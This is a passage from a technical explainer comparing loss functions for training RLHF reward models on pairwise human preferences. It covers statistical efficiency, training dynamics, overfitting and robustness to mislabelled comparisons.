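The advantage of log loss almost disappears without near-certain pairs. If θ were 0.2 in the example, judges would prefer the better response 55% and 69% of the time, and squared loss would be 99.8% as efficient as log loss. The repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* gives a rough idea of how consistent human judgements are. If a person judges a pair twice, independently choosing a given response with probability q each time, the two judgements agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². The repeat rates of 73.9% and 58.6% then correspond to q of about 0.85 and 0.71. In a one-parameter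 model with equal numbers of these two kinds of pair, squared loss would be about 95% as efficient as log loss. A developer using it would lose the equivalent of about one comparison in twenty, which matters less than most other considerations. Log loss may have a larger advantage on questions with a single correct answer, because nearly all judges may prefer that answer.

In the original example, squared loss on gaps settles at θ = 0.254 rather than 1, even with unlimited data, because it fits a straight line to a curve. It still discards no information, because its estimate and the log-loss estimate both depend on the labels only through Σ yx, so anyone who knows which pairs were compared can calculate one from the other. This conversion works for scores that are linear in their parameters, but not for a whole neural network. Developers also tend to use the linear scores without converting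 them. *From Social to Individuals* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) reports that Bradley–Terry fits are more precise than the linear squared-loss fit on real crowdsourced comparisons.

Absolute loss on probabilities has no variance to compare, because its expected value in this example keeps falling as θ grows.

Log loss is efficient because it is the likelihood of the data, but it can stop being the likelihood when the comparisons come from rankings. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF, people ranked several responses at once, and the developers split each ranking into all its pairs. Those pairs are not independent, so log loss on them is not the likelihood of the ranking. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) shows that log loss on the split pairs then has a sandwich variance, which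 is larger than the variance from the likelihood of the whole ranking.

### Near-certain preferences are hard to measure

For a single pair with n judgements, the observed share of judges who prefer A has a standard error of √(w/n). The linear gap 2q − 1 doubles that error. The log-odds divide it by w, which gives 1/√(nw). The two scales therefore behave in opposite ways as preferences become more lopsided:

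| Share who prefer A | Standard error of linear gap, 100 judgements | Standard error of log-odds gap, 100 judgements | Judgements needed for a log-odds error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.33 | about 280 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.0 | about 2,500 |
| 0.999 | 0.006 | 3.2 | about 25,000 |

The last two log-odds errors are underestimates, because the fitted log-odds are infinite when all 100 judges prefer A. The chance of that is 37% at q = 0.99 and 90% at q = 0.999.

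On the linear scale, q = 0.99 and q = 0.999 differ by only 0.018, so the small errors in the linear column do not mean that least squares has learned more. 100 judgements are too few to distinguish the two values reliably on either scale.

The better response is easiest to identify in near-certain pairs, even though these pairs are the hardest to measure. At q = 0.99, the majority of three judges is right 99.97% of the time. At q = 0.51, it takes about 6,800 judges for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

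In terms of the true gap, the number of judgements needed for a given log-odds error is proportional to

1/w = 2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)

which grows exponentially. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that the known sample requirements of Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood grow exponentially in the largest reward, and that the inverse Fisher information scales similarly. They suggest judging a reward model by how often it orders two typical responses wrongly. That measure ignores the scale of the scores, so it does not penalise a model for failing to distinguish odds of 100 to 1 from odds of 1,000 to 1.

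### Guarantees for finite samples

The variances above are large-sample approximations. Other work proves bounds that hold for a given finite number of comparisons, but most of these bounds cover a single method, so they do not rank the losses directly.

Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014), in *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, ask how many comparisons are enough to recover the best ranking exactly. HodgeRank, a least-squares method, fits score differences to each pair's win rate or its log-odds, depending on the version. It converges to the best ranking when the Bradley–Terry model holds. Bradley–Terry maximum likelihood converges to that ranking under a weaker condition, which includes the model as a special case.

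Recovering the scores themselves is harder. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) consider d items with scores between −B and B. They prove that, with n comparisons, maximum likelihood estimates the score gaps between compared pairs with a mean squared error of at most a constant times d/n, and that no other method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. The constants depend on B, and without a limit on B the worst-case error is unbounded for every method. Numerical ratings have the same d/n rate, so the choice between ratings and comparisons depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is, rather than on how many the developer can afford.

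Zhu and colleagues extend the result to a reward model that fits a final linear layer with d parameters to fixed features. With probability at least 1 − δ, and enough variety in the compared pairs, the root-mean-square error of the gaps in the dataset is at most a constant times

√( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) ), where γ = 1 / (2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB))

L bounds the length of the feature vectors and B bounds the length of the parameter vector, so no reward exceeds LB in absolute value. The value of γ is w at a gap of LB. This makes 1/γ about 5 when LB is 1, about 150 when LB is 5, and about 22,000 when LB is 10. Since γ is squared in the guarantee, the number of comparisons grows roughly as e^(2LB).

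This is pessimistic in two ways. It treats every pair as if it were as uninformative as the worst one. Even then, if no gap exceeds LB, the large-sample formula gives a mean squared error of at most d/(γn), with only one factor of 1/γ. (Accurate gaps on the dataset are also no guarantee of a good policy, since an optimiser may pick responses that the data hardly cover.)

Both analyses restrict the fitted scores to a range chosen in advance. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (Li and Xu, 2026) removes that restriction but still assumes that the true gaps are bounded. Without the restriction, no finite scores minimize the log loss if the data are separated, meaning that some setting of the parameters scores every observed winner above its loser. Multiplying all those scores by a larger number always reduces the loss. Li and Xu prove that above a certain sample size, which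 depends on which pairs were compared, a finite minimizer exists with high probability. With enough further data, its error matches the best achievable rate up to constant and logarithmic factors.

Their analysis also identifies a bias that the usual variance formula omits. The bias makes fitted gaps too extreme, by about (2q − 1)/(2nw) for a single pair. At q = 0.9 with 100 judgements, it is about 0.04, which is small compared with the standard error of 0.33.

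A penalty on large scores always gives finite estimates, but Li and Xu point out that if the data remain separated, the size of the estimate mainly reflects the strength of the penalty. This seems important for neural reward models, which can often fit all their training labels. Whether a reported gap is 8 or 4 may then depend more on when training stopped than on the judges.

### Choosing better pairs

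A developer who needs accurate log-odds may gain more from choosing different pairs than from changing the loss. In the earlier example, 90% of judges prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C and, under the Bradley–Terry model, 98.8% prefer A to C. If 200 judges compare A with C directly, the standard error of the log-odds gap is 0.64. If instead 100 compare A with B and the other 100 compare B with C, the sum of the two gaps has a standard error of 0.47.

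The advantage of comparing through intermediate responses grows with the gap between the two responses. Dividing a gap of R into R steps of size 1, and splitting the n judgements equally between the steps, gives an estimate of the gap with a variance of about 5.1R²/n, while comparing the two responses directly gives about e^R/n. At R = 10, the variance is about 510/n with intermediate steps and 22,000/n without them, provided suitable intermediate responses exist.

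The errors add up along the chain like electrical resistances in series, and parallel chains reduce the error as parallel wires reduce resistance. In *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, Han, Luo and Xu (2026) give a bound on the error in the estimated gap between two items. It contains the effective resistance between the items in the network of comparisons, plus a term for how well connected the whole network is.

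Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use intermediate opponents in online RLHF, where judges label new responses as the policy trains. They trace the exponential factor to dividing by the slope of the logistic curve, which converts an error in probability into an error in reward. If the second response always comes from the original model, an improving policy wins nearly every comparison, so the comparisons provide little information about how to improve it further. Their method keeps the log loss but periodically replaces the opponent with a better policy and adds a bonus for exploration. The number of comparisons it needs grows as R⁷, where R is the reward range.

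This was the first bound for online RLHF under the Bradley–Terry model to avoid exponential growth, but its practical benefit is limited. Ignoring constants, R⁷ is smaller than e^R only when R exceeds about 21.5, which corresponds to odds of two billion to one. At R = 10, R⁷ is ten million while e^R is about 22,000. The experiment on opponents is more persuasive. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a reward model in place of human judges, drawing one response from the original model left the distribution of rewards almost unchanged between the second and third rounds of training. Drawing both from the current policy produced a clearer change. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes later work that also avoids the exponential factor by targeting the probability of winning instead of the reward.

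### Does it matter that log loss is unbounded?

John Langford, a machine learning researcher, argued against log loss in *Optimal Proxy Loss for Classification*, a blog post about which loss to minimise when the aim is to classify correctly. Clipping predictions to between 0 and 1 bounds squared loss, but log loss has no upper limit, so simple theorems about how many examples a learner needs do not apply to it without extra assumptions. Langford concluded that optimising log loss can be unstable in ways that optimising the alternatives is not.

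A rare event can dominate the expected log loss without appearing in the data. If a reward model gives every pair a gap of 1,000 and its predicted winner loses one comparison in 1,000, its expected log loss is about 1. But a sample of 100 comparisons has a 90% chance of containing no mistakes, in which case the measured loss is practically zero. Under squared loss on probabilities, mistakes this rare could add at most 0.001 to the expected loss.

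Bounding the scores restores the guarantees. If no two scores differ by more than R, the log loss is at most log(1 + e^R), which is barely more than R when R is large. Under standard bounds, estimating the average loss then takes about R² times as many comparisons as for a loss between 0 and 1. The limits on the scores can be wide. In the setting of *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), scores between −5 and 5 still allow a win probability of 0.99995.

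With a loose limit, the exponential factor still matters to anyone who wants accurate gaps, because the logistic curve is nearly flat at a gap of 10. But squared loss on probabilities has the same problem, since it estimates the same log-odds from the same judgements. Shah and colleagues showed that the worst-case error of every method diverges without a limit on the true scores. Langford's objection is a good reason to limit the scores, but a weaker reason to give up log loss.

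Some guarantees also favour log loss. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) discusses "first-order" bounds, which become tighter when the outcomes are nearly predictable. Log loss can achieve these bounds where squared loss fails to, if the true model is among the candidates. This fits the worked example, in which log loss gained most from the near-certain pairs. Without assuming that the true model is among the candidates, the paper's worst-case guarantees have the same form for both losses.

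*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) also favours log loss, but on economic grounds. It assumes that learning uses resources and shows that log loss leads to more informative predictions than the Brier score, because it rewards each refinement of a probability more. The argument holds fixed both the resources learning requires and the scale of the loss, and the paper acknowledges that rescaling can overturn the result. Near q = ½, for example, tripling the Brier score makes it reward refinement more than log loss does. Since tripling a loss does not change its minimiser, this argument for log loss is weaker than the variance calculation.

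Langford preferred hinge loss, a piecewise linear loss used in classification, and absolute loss, which has the same excess as hinge loss when predictions lie between 0 and 1. If the true probability is slightly below ½, at ½ − ε, and the model predicts ½ and picks the wrong side, its error rate is 2ε higher than the best classifier's. Its excess absolute loss is ε, but its excess squared loss is only ε². An excess squared loss of 0.0001 can therefore accompany an extra error rate of 0.02, while the same excess absolute loss can accompany an extra error rate of at most 0.0002.

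This comparison assumes that a learner gets equally close to the minimum of each loss. When a model with a fixed number of parameters is correct, the excess squared loss typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, whereas general bounds on the excess absolute loss shrink only as 1/√n. The square root of the excess squared loss therefore typically shrinks at the same rate as the bounds for absolute loss.

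## How do the losses behave under noisy gradient training?

The comparison of variances above assumed that training reaches the minimum of the loss. Developers fit neural reward models by gradient descent, which moves towards the minimum in small steps and usually stops short of it. Each step calculates the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, on a small batch of comparisons. It then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, by the gradient times a step size η that the developer chooses. Two losses with the same minimum can therefore produce different reward models, because training may approach the minimum much more slowly with one than with the other.

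### How much one comparison moves the gap

A comparison affects the parameters only through its reward gap Δ, so the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ determines how much the comparison counts. For log loss, this derivative is p − y, where p = σ(Δ). For squared loss on probabilities, the chain rule adds a factor of p(1 − p), the slope of the logistic curve, so the derivative is 2p(1 − p)(p − y). The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the gap upwards when the first response won (y = 1).

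| Loss | Derivative | Push at Δ = −5 | Push at Δ = 0 | Push at Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | p − y | 0.993 | 0.5 | 0.007 |
| Squared loss on probabilities | 2p(1 − p)(p − y) | 0.013 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |
| Absolute loss on probabilities | ±p(1 − p) | 0.007 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
| Squared loss on gaps | 2(Δ − s) | 12 | 2 | −8 |
| Absolute loss on gaps | ±1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

At a gap of −5, the model gives the winner a probability of only 0.0067. Log loss has nearly its maximum gradient here. Squared and absolute loss on probabilities have gradients near zero because the logistic curve is almost flat at this point, which is called saturation. Squared loss on gaps has the largest gradient, but it also pulls a correct gap of 5 back towards 1.

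Northeastern University's course notes *Logistic Regression Trained with Different Loss Functions* point out that the gradient of squared loss on probabilities is largest when the model gives the winner a probability of ⅓, a gap of about −0.69, and shrinks for worse predictions. The notes tentatively interpret this as robustness, since a label that contradicts a confident prediction may be a mistake. But if the label is right, the model learns slowly from it.

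Suppose every judge prefers A but the model starts with a gap of −5. With a small step size η, log loss takes about 6/η steps to bring the gap up to 0. Squared loss on probabilities takes about 83/η, absolute loss on probabilities about 158/η, and squared loss on gaps 0.9/η. From a gap of −10, log loss takes about 11/η steps and squared loss on probabilities about 11,000/η.

A new reward model rarely starts in this position because its final layer usually begins with small weights. Most gaps are therefore near zero, where the two losses differ only by a factor of two. Saturation is more likely to matter when a developer retrains an existing reward model on judgements that contradict its earlier ones.

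### Why squared loss on probabilities is not convex

A loss is convex in the gap if its slope never decreases as the gap grows, which rules out separate valleys. The second derivative of log loss is p(1 − p), which is always positive. When the first response won, the second derivative of squared loss on probabilities is

2p(1 − p)²(3p − 1)

which is negative whenever p is below ⅓. For a single pair this does little harm, since the expected loss (p − q)² plus a constant still has only one minimum. The trouble starts when pairs share parameters.

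Suppose that, in the earlier model where a response's score is θ times its number of correct facts, there are only two comparisons. In one, the winner has ten more correct facts than the loser. In the other, the loser has one more than the winner. The total squared loss on probabilities is lowest at θ ≈ 0.2, where it is about 0.32. But if training starts at θ = −1, the loss is 1.07 and falls towards 1 as θ becomes more negative, so gradient descent keeps moving θ away from the minimum. The comparison with the ten-fact difference should correct θ, but it has saturated, so its gradient is too small to do so. Log loss leads to θ ≈ 0.28 from any starting point.

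The combination of loss and curve causes this, not the Brier score itself. Zhou and colleagues note that every proper loss has an equivalent convex loss for real-valued predictions. The logistic curve gives that convex version for log loss, and the straight line described earlier gives it for the Brier score. Squared loss on probabilities combines the Brier score with the logistic curve instead of the straight line.

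The benefit of convexity is less clear. If the developer trains only a final linear layer on fixed features, convexity guarantees that every local minimum is a global one. If the developer trains the rest of the network too, even log loss is not convex in the parameters. Zhou and colleagues also prove that non-convex losses are compatible with their theory of human choice. This removes a theoretical objection to such losses, but it doesn't show that gradient descent will find their minimum.

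### How much the gap fluctuates

Gradient noise is the random difference between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on all the data. Its variance is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons in the batch, as *Emergence of heavy tails in homogenized stochastic gradient descent* (2024) sets out formally. Noise keeps the parameters moving even at the minimum, because individual batches still give nonzero gradients there, although these average to zero.

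In the simplest case, a single pair has its own gap and each step uses one fresh judgement, with variance w = q(1 − q) as before. At the best gap, the log-loss gradient is q − y, so its variance is also w. The curvature (the second derivative of the expected loss) is w too. Among the losses compared here, only log loss has this equality, which is why the sandwich formula above simplified to the inverse of the Fisher information.

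Under squared loss on probabilities, the gradient 2w(q − y) has variance 4w³, and the curvature is 2w². Under squared loss on gaps, the targets ±1 have variance 4w, so the gradient 2(Δ − s) has variance 16w, and the curvature is 2.

Suppose the gap is off by e. If c is the curvature and ξ the noise, one step changes the error to

(1 − ηc)e − ηξ

Each step shrinks the old error and adds new noise. Once the two effects balance, the variance V of the gap satisfies V = (1 − ηc)²V + η² × noise variance. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, give the exact solution, η × noise variance / (c(2 − ηc)). For small steps it is approximately

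V ≈ η × noise variance / (2 × curvature)

The old error shrinks by a factor of e (2.72) in about 1/(ηc) steps, which serves here as the settling time.

| Loss | Noise variance | Curvature | Variance of the gap | Settling time in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | w | w | η/2 | 1/(ηw) |
| Squared loss on probabilities | 4w³ | 2w² | ηw | 1/(2ηw²) |
| Squared loss on gaps | 16w | 2 | 4ηw | 1/(2η) |

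Absolute loss on probabilities has no row because it has no finite best gap to fluctuate around. With a step size of 0.1, the formulas give the following values.

| Loss | Standard deviation, q = 0.5 | Settling time, q = 0.5 | Standard deviation, q = 0.99 | Settling time, q = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.22 | 40 | 0.22 | about 1,000 |
| Squared loss on probabilities | 0.16 | 80 | 0.03 | about 51,000 |
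| Squared loss on gaps | 0.32 | 5 | 0.06 | 5 |

For a single pair, none of log loss, squared loss on probabilities and squared loss on gaps is inherently less noisy than the others. Each gradient is a multiplier times the difference between the predicted probability and the label, and the multiplier scales the useful part of the gradient and the noise together. At q = 0.99, squared loss on probabilities looks much steadier than log loss only because its gap hardly moves. If the developer adjusts the step size for each loss so that the pair settles in T steps, the variance of the gap is 1/(2wT) under both. Squared loss on gaps has the same noise once its gaps are converted to probabilities with its own linear function.

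The differences appear when all pairs share one step size. Log loss takes about 25 times as long to settle a pair with 99% agreement as an evenly split pair, and squared loss on probabilities takes about 640 times as long. To settle the 99% pair in 1,000 steps, squared loss on probabilities needs a step size of about 5.1. By the same formula, the gap of an evenly split pair would then fluctuate with a standard deviation of about 1.1, enough to move its predicted probability between roughly 0.25 and 0.75. Log loss settles the 99% pair about as quickly with a step size of 0.1, and the standard deviation of the evenly split pair's gap is then 0.22.

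Squared loss on gaps makes all pairs settle at the same speed, which is an advantage in training. But it also compresses the scale, as described earlier, so the difference between 99% and 99.9% agreement is well below the fluctuation of 0.06.

### Where the approximation fails

The formula is accurate only when ηc is small. The exact variance grows without bound as ηc approaches 2, and beyond that point the steps overshoot by more each time. Under squared loss on gaps, ηc reaches 2 at η = 1. Under log loss, whose curvature never exceeds ¼, η must be at least 8 to reach that point. A developer who switches losses without changing the step size may therefore see training fail for reasons unrelated to what the loss estimates.

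It also assumes that the curvature is the same at every value of the gap. *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports that the usual theory, which assumes constant Gaussian noise and a quadratic loss, no longer holds at large step sizes. Log loss on a near-certain pair does not fit those assumptions very well. At q = 0.99 and η = 0.1, about 99 judgements in 100 raise the gap by 0.001 each, and the remaining one lowers it by 0.099.

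Because the logistic curve bends, the fluctuation also shifts the average gap. Under log loss, the predicted probability averages exactly q once training has settled, but the gap averages about η(2q − 1)/4 too far from zero. At η = 0.1 and q = 0.99, the excess is only about 0.02. Hu and colleagues prove that averaging the parameters over recent steps reduces the fluctuation but does not generally remove this kind of error when the loss is not quadratic. *Bridging the Gap between Constant Step Size Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), which uses logistic regression as an example, proposes combining averages from runs at two step sizes to cancel most of the error. Squared loss on gaps has no such shift in this example because its gradient is linear.

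Developers usually shrink the step size towards the end of training, which reduces the fluctuation under every loss. Slow settling is harder to fix, because smaller steps make it worse. If the step sizes over a whole run add up to 100, pairs with up to about 99% agreement have time to settle under log loss, but only those with up to about 92% do under squared loss on probabilities.

In real reward models, pairs share parameters, so the prediction for a near-certain pair can settle through what the model learns from other pairs. Many developers use Adam, an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradients. This division removes much of the difference in overall scale between losses, but it can't restore the weight of a saturated comparison relative to the others in its batch.

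### When the model can fit every label

It is convenient to assume fresh judgements at each step, but a preference dataset often has only one judgement per pair, and training may reuse that judgement many times. A large network may then fit every label, and if it does, log loss has no finite minimiser, as explained above.

A pair with its own gap and a single judgement shows how the scores grow. Under log loss, starting from zero, the gap after n small steps satisfies

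Δ + e^Δ ≈ ηn + 1

so it soon grows like the logarithm of ηn. The same calculation for the other losses gives these gaps:

| Loss | ηn = 100 | ηn = 10,000 | ηn = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 4.6 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Squared loss on probabilities | 2.8 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Absolute loss on probabilities | 4.5 | 9.2 | 13.8 |
| Squared loss on gaps | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The judges contributed the same single choice to every cell. Squared loss on probabilities slows the growth of the scores but doesn't stop it, so a bounded loss does not guarantee bounded scores.

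Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove the general result for linear models. Under log loss, the length of the parameter vector grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, while its direction converges very slowly to the one that separates the data by the widest margin. The ranking of new examples can therefore keep improving long after the training loss is close to zero. The loss on held-out data grows if the final direction misclassifies any of those examples, because the model assigns higher and higher probability to the wrong answers.

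They observed this pattern in an image classifier. Between the 50th and 4,000th pass through the training data, the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The length of the last layer's weights roughly doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. They concluded that developers should use the held-out error rate, not the held-out loss, to decide when to stop training.

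That advice suits a classifier better than a reward model. With a KL penalty, the best policy depends on Δ/β, so doubling every gap has the same effect as halving β. Training the reward model for longer without changing β therefore in effect weakens the penalty, even if the reward model's ranking stays the same.

Noisy labels weaken the case for long training even when only the ranking matters. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies models with more parameters than examples, where a logistic curve gives the probability of each label, so no label is certain. It proves that the predicted probabilities approach the true ones as the data grow if training stops at a well-chosen time. Without early stopping, the expected log loss on new data is unbounded and the error in the probabilities does not vanish.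 For a broad class of such problems, any model that fits every training label also needs exponentially many examples to classify nearly as well as possible, while early stopping needs only polynomially many.

This seems closer to human comparisons than Soudry and colleagues' images, most of which have one correct label. People often contradict their own earlier comparisons, as the repeat test showed. But the theorem assumes that training stops at the best time, which depends on the unknown true parameters, so in practice a developer has to estimate it from held-out comparisons.

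Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, connect the problem to reward models. They cite InstructGPT's developers, who found that a reward model's held-out loss can rise after a single epoch, and they reproduce the problem with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Fitting with log loss puts an infinite gap between the scores of the first and third responses, and 27% of the time the gap has the wrong sign. In those cases, an optimiser that maximises the fitted score would choose the third response, whose true score is 0.

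Early stopping helps here because the single judgement contributes only about a thousandth of the average gradient. If every score starts at zero and training stops at ηn = 50, the well-measured gap has settled near its true value of 1. The other gap is about 0.53 if the single judgement was right and 0.45 if it was wrong. Its sign is correct either way, but this is partly luck, since the best response gained its score from the other 1,000 comparisons. Zhu and colleagues instead propose moving each label gradually towards the model's own prediction during training. Pairs with many judgements still converge to the observed shares, while rarely judged pairs lose their influence before the model has moved far to fit them.

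Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, also keeps the gaps finite, but its strength determines their size. For a pair with one judgement, adding (λ/2)Δ² to the log loss gives a gap of about 3.4 at λ = 0.01 and 5.2 at λ = 0.001. Wu and colleagues show that stopping early has a similar effect to penalising the squared length of the parameter vector. For a wide class of convex losses, each stopping time corresponds to a penalty strength at which the ratio of the two solutions' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415 and their directions differ by at most 45 degrees. This correspondence is loose, and a factor of three in the size of the gaps would matter a great deal to a policy trained on them.

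Under log loss, the estimate therefore depends on when training stops and how strong the weight decay is. With squared loss on gaps, the estimate depends less on these settings because the loss has a finite solution. If many settings of a linear model fit every target, gradient descent from zero finds the one with the shortest parameter vector, as Soudry and colleagues note. But a finite gap can still be wrong. A single judgement gives a gap of 1, which means certainty on the linear scale, even if only 70% of judges would have made the same choice.

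### What experiments have measured

Most experiments on squared loss in neural networks concern classification, where log loss is usually called cross-entropy. The best known, *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy* (Hui and Belkin, 2020), compares the two on 28 tasks in language, speech and vision, using settings that other researchers had tuned for cross-entropy. Hui and Belkin adjusted only the learning rate (the step size), apart from rescaling the loss on tasks with many classes. Squared loss was at least as accurate on 22 tasks, and its results varied less between random starting points on 21.

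Many of the differences were small. The language tasks with two classes most resemble comparisons. On one of these, recognising paraphrases in news text, a version of the language model BERT scored 83.8% with squared loss and 82.1% with cross-entropy. On another, a much larger set of paired questions, it scored 88.9% with both. Cross-entropy had its clearest advantage on an image classifier, which scored 77.0% with cross-entropy and 74.6% with squared loss.

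Although Hui and Belkin call their loss the Brier score, it is much closer to squared loss on gaps because they applied it to the network's raw outputs. They had to remove the softmax, which generalises the logistic curve to several classes, because it seemed to impede training, as one would expect from saturation. They also cite an experiment by Golik and colleagues in which squared error outperformed cross-entropy when pretraining had provided a good starting point. These results are a good reason to doubt that accurate rankings always require log loss. They don't show whether the scores have a useful scale, since Hui and Belkin measured classification performance, not calibration.

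Later theory supports both of these points. *Super-fast Rates of Convergence for Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) proves that networks trained with squared loss converge fast under a condition that keeps the true probabilities away from ½. Preference data would often violate this condition because judges are nearly evenly split on many pairs.

Tsiolis, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression*, isolate the effect of the softmax in a model with K classes and noiseless labels. Squared loss on the softmax probabilities takes time proportional to K to learn a class of a given frequency, while cross-entropy takes time proportional to log K. Late in training, a model's cross-entropy falls at best as 1/√t if it is trained with squared loss, where t is the training time, and as 1/t if it is trained with cross-entropy. Squared loss converges exponentially fast when it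 is applied to the raw outputs, without the softmax.

The factor of K comes from the start of training, when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1/K and is deep in the saturated region. A comparison has two outcomes, and the model usually starts by giving each a probability near ½, so this part of the disadvantage nearly disappears. The slower final phase remains, which matches the slower growth of the gap in the table above.

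Most direct measurements of gradient noise come from other kinds of model. A common measure is the noise scale, which is the variance of per-example gradients, summed over all parameters, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. It is roughly the batch size at which noise and signal in a step are equal. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) estimates it for language models by comparing the lengths of gradients from batches of 1 and 64 examples, averaged over 4,096 batches. A developer could do the same for a reward model under each loss with little compute.

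*OpenGNS* (2026), a collection of noise-scale measurements for vision, language and diffusion models, finds that the noise scale depends mainly on the training loss a model has reached and hardly on the model's size. If a model learns faster with one reward loss than with another, comparing noise scales after the same number of steps would confuse the effect of the loss function with the effect of training progress. Matching the two models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons would be fairer.

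The measurement closest to RLHF is in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which tracked gradients during PPO. PPO trains a policy together with a value model, a second network that learns by regression to predict future reward. As the batch grew from 256 to 2,048, the policy's gradients shrank almost as fast as pure noise would. The value model's gradients stayed about the same size and were substantially noisier. This is weak evidence against using squared error for a reward model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons, because the policy and value model learn different things and the value model's targets change as the policy improves.

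## What happens when some labels are wrong?

A judge who prefers explanation A may click on B by mistake, which produces a wrong label. Another judge may prefer B although most people prefer A, and that label is correct even though it also goes against the majority. If 70% of judges prefer A, about 30% of the labels should favour B, and a reward model can't learn q without those labels. Ideally, a method would remove the mistaken labels and keep the ones that reflect real disagreement.

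Wrong labels are hard to identify because they look the same in the data as correctly recorded judgements that favour the worse response. *PORT* (2026) cites estimates that 20–40% of the labels in commonly used preference datasets are wrong. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated 300,000 judgements from the Bradley–Terry model with no recording errors, and 33.6% of them went against the response with the higher true score. Counting those judgements as mistakes would wrongly give an error rate of about a third.

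Simulations can separate honest variation in choices from error. In *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), the artificial judge makes most of its choices at random, with probabilities given by a logistic curve, to represent honest variation. It then flips each choice with a fixed probability to represent error.

### What flips do to the reward gap

Let ε be the probability that the recorded label is the opposite of the real judgement, and suppose it is the same for every pair. The share of recorded labels that favour A is then

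q̃ = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q)

which rearranges to q̃ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(q − ½). Flips pull every share towards ½. Log loss and squared loss on probabilities are proper, so they learn the share in the data, which is now q̃ instead of q. With ε = 0.2, the gaps change as follows.

| Share who prefer A | Recorded share | Log-odds gap, before and after flips | Linear gap, before and after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
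| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.41 → 0.24 | 0.2 → 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 2.20 → 1.05 | 0.8 → 0.48 |
| 0.99 | 0.794 | 4.60 → 1.35 | 0.98 → 0.59 |
| 0.999 | 0.799 | 6.91 → 1.38 | 0.998 → 0.60 |

The gaps in both columns keep the same order. The linear gaps all shrink by the same factor, 0.6, so a developer can recover the original gaps by rescaling. The log-odds gaps shrink unevenly and can never exceed log((1 − ε)/ε), or 1.39 here, so flipped labels remove most of the difference between strong and overwhelming preferences.

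Wrong labels are more likely to change the order when pairs share parameters. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) gives a counterexample for log loss that is easy to adapt to comparisons. Suppose each correct fact adds exactly 1 to a response's score and a rude remark adds an unknown amount b, presumably negative. In three pairs, the rude response has 5, 10 and 11 more correct facts than the polite one, and judges prefer it only in the last. Minimizing log loss gives b = −10.51, which orders all three pairs correctly. With 30% of labels flipped, it gives b = −9.86, which scores the rude response higher in the second pair as well. This happens because the original b gave the polite response a probability close to 1 in the first pair, so flipped labels there produce a large loss, and raising b reduces it.

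In that example, the model can't shrink the value of a fact, as it naturally would in response to noisy labels. When all the weights are free, log loss often does better. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that if flips are independent of the features and the features follow a Gaussian distribution, DPO still estimates the direction of a linear reward without bias. Robust methods can then improve the scale of the scores but not their direction, which determines the ranking. For squared loss on gaps, Manwani and Sastry prove, without assuming Gaussian features, that uniform flips at rate ε only multiply all the weights of a linear fit by 1 − 2ε.

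### Losses that uniform flips cannot mislead

Some losses have the same minimum with and without flips, whatever the model. Write z for the reward gap in favour of the recorded winner and ℓ(z) for the loss, and suppose that

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = K

for some constant K. This is the symmetry condition. Let R be a reward model's expected loss on clean labels. A flip replaces ℓ(z) with ℓ(−z), which equals K − ℓ(z), so the expected loss on noisy labels is

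(1 − ε)R + ε(K − R) = (1 − 2ε)R + εK

If ε is below ½, the factor 1 − 2ε is positive, so any reward model with a lower loss than another on clean labels also has a lower loss on noisy ones. The minimiser therefore stays the same, and the developer does not need to know ε.

Absolute loss on probabilities satisfies the condition, since the losses for the two possible labels add up to (1 − σ(z)) + (1 − σ(−z)) = 1 at every gap z. In the example with the rude remark, it gives b ≈ −10.53 with or without flipped labels. Log loss and squared loss on probabilities don't satisfy the condition, because their sums change with the gap. For log loss, the sum is 1.39 at a gap of 0 and 5.01 at a gap of 5. For squared loss, it varies between ½ and 1.

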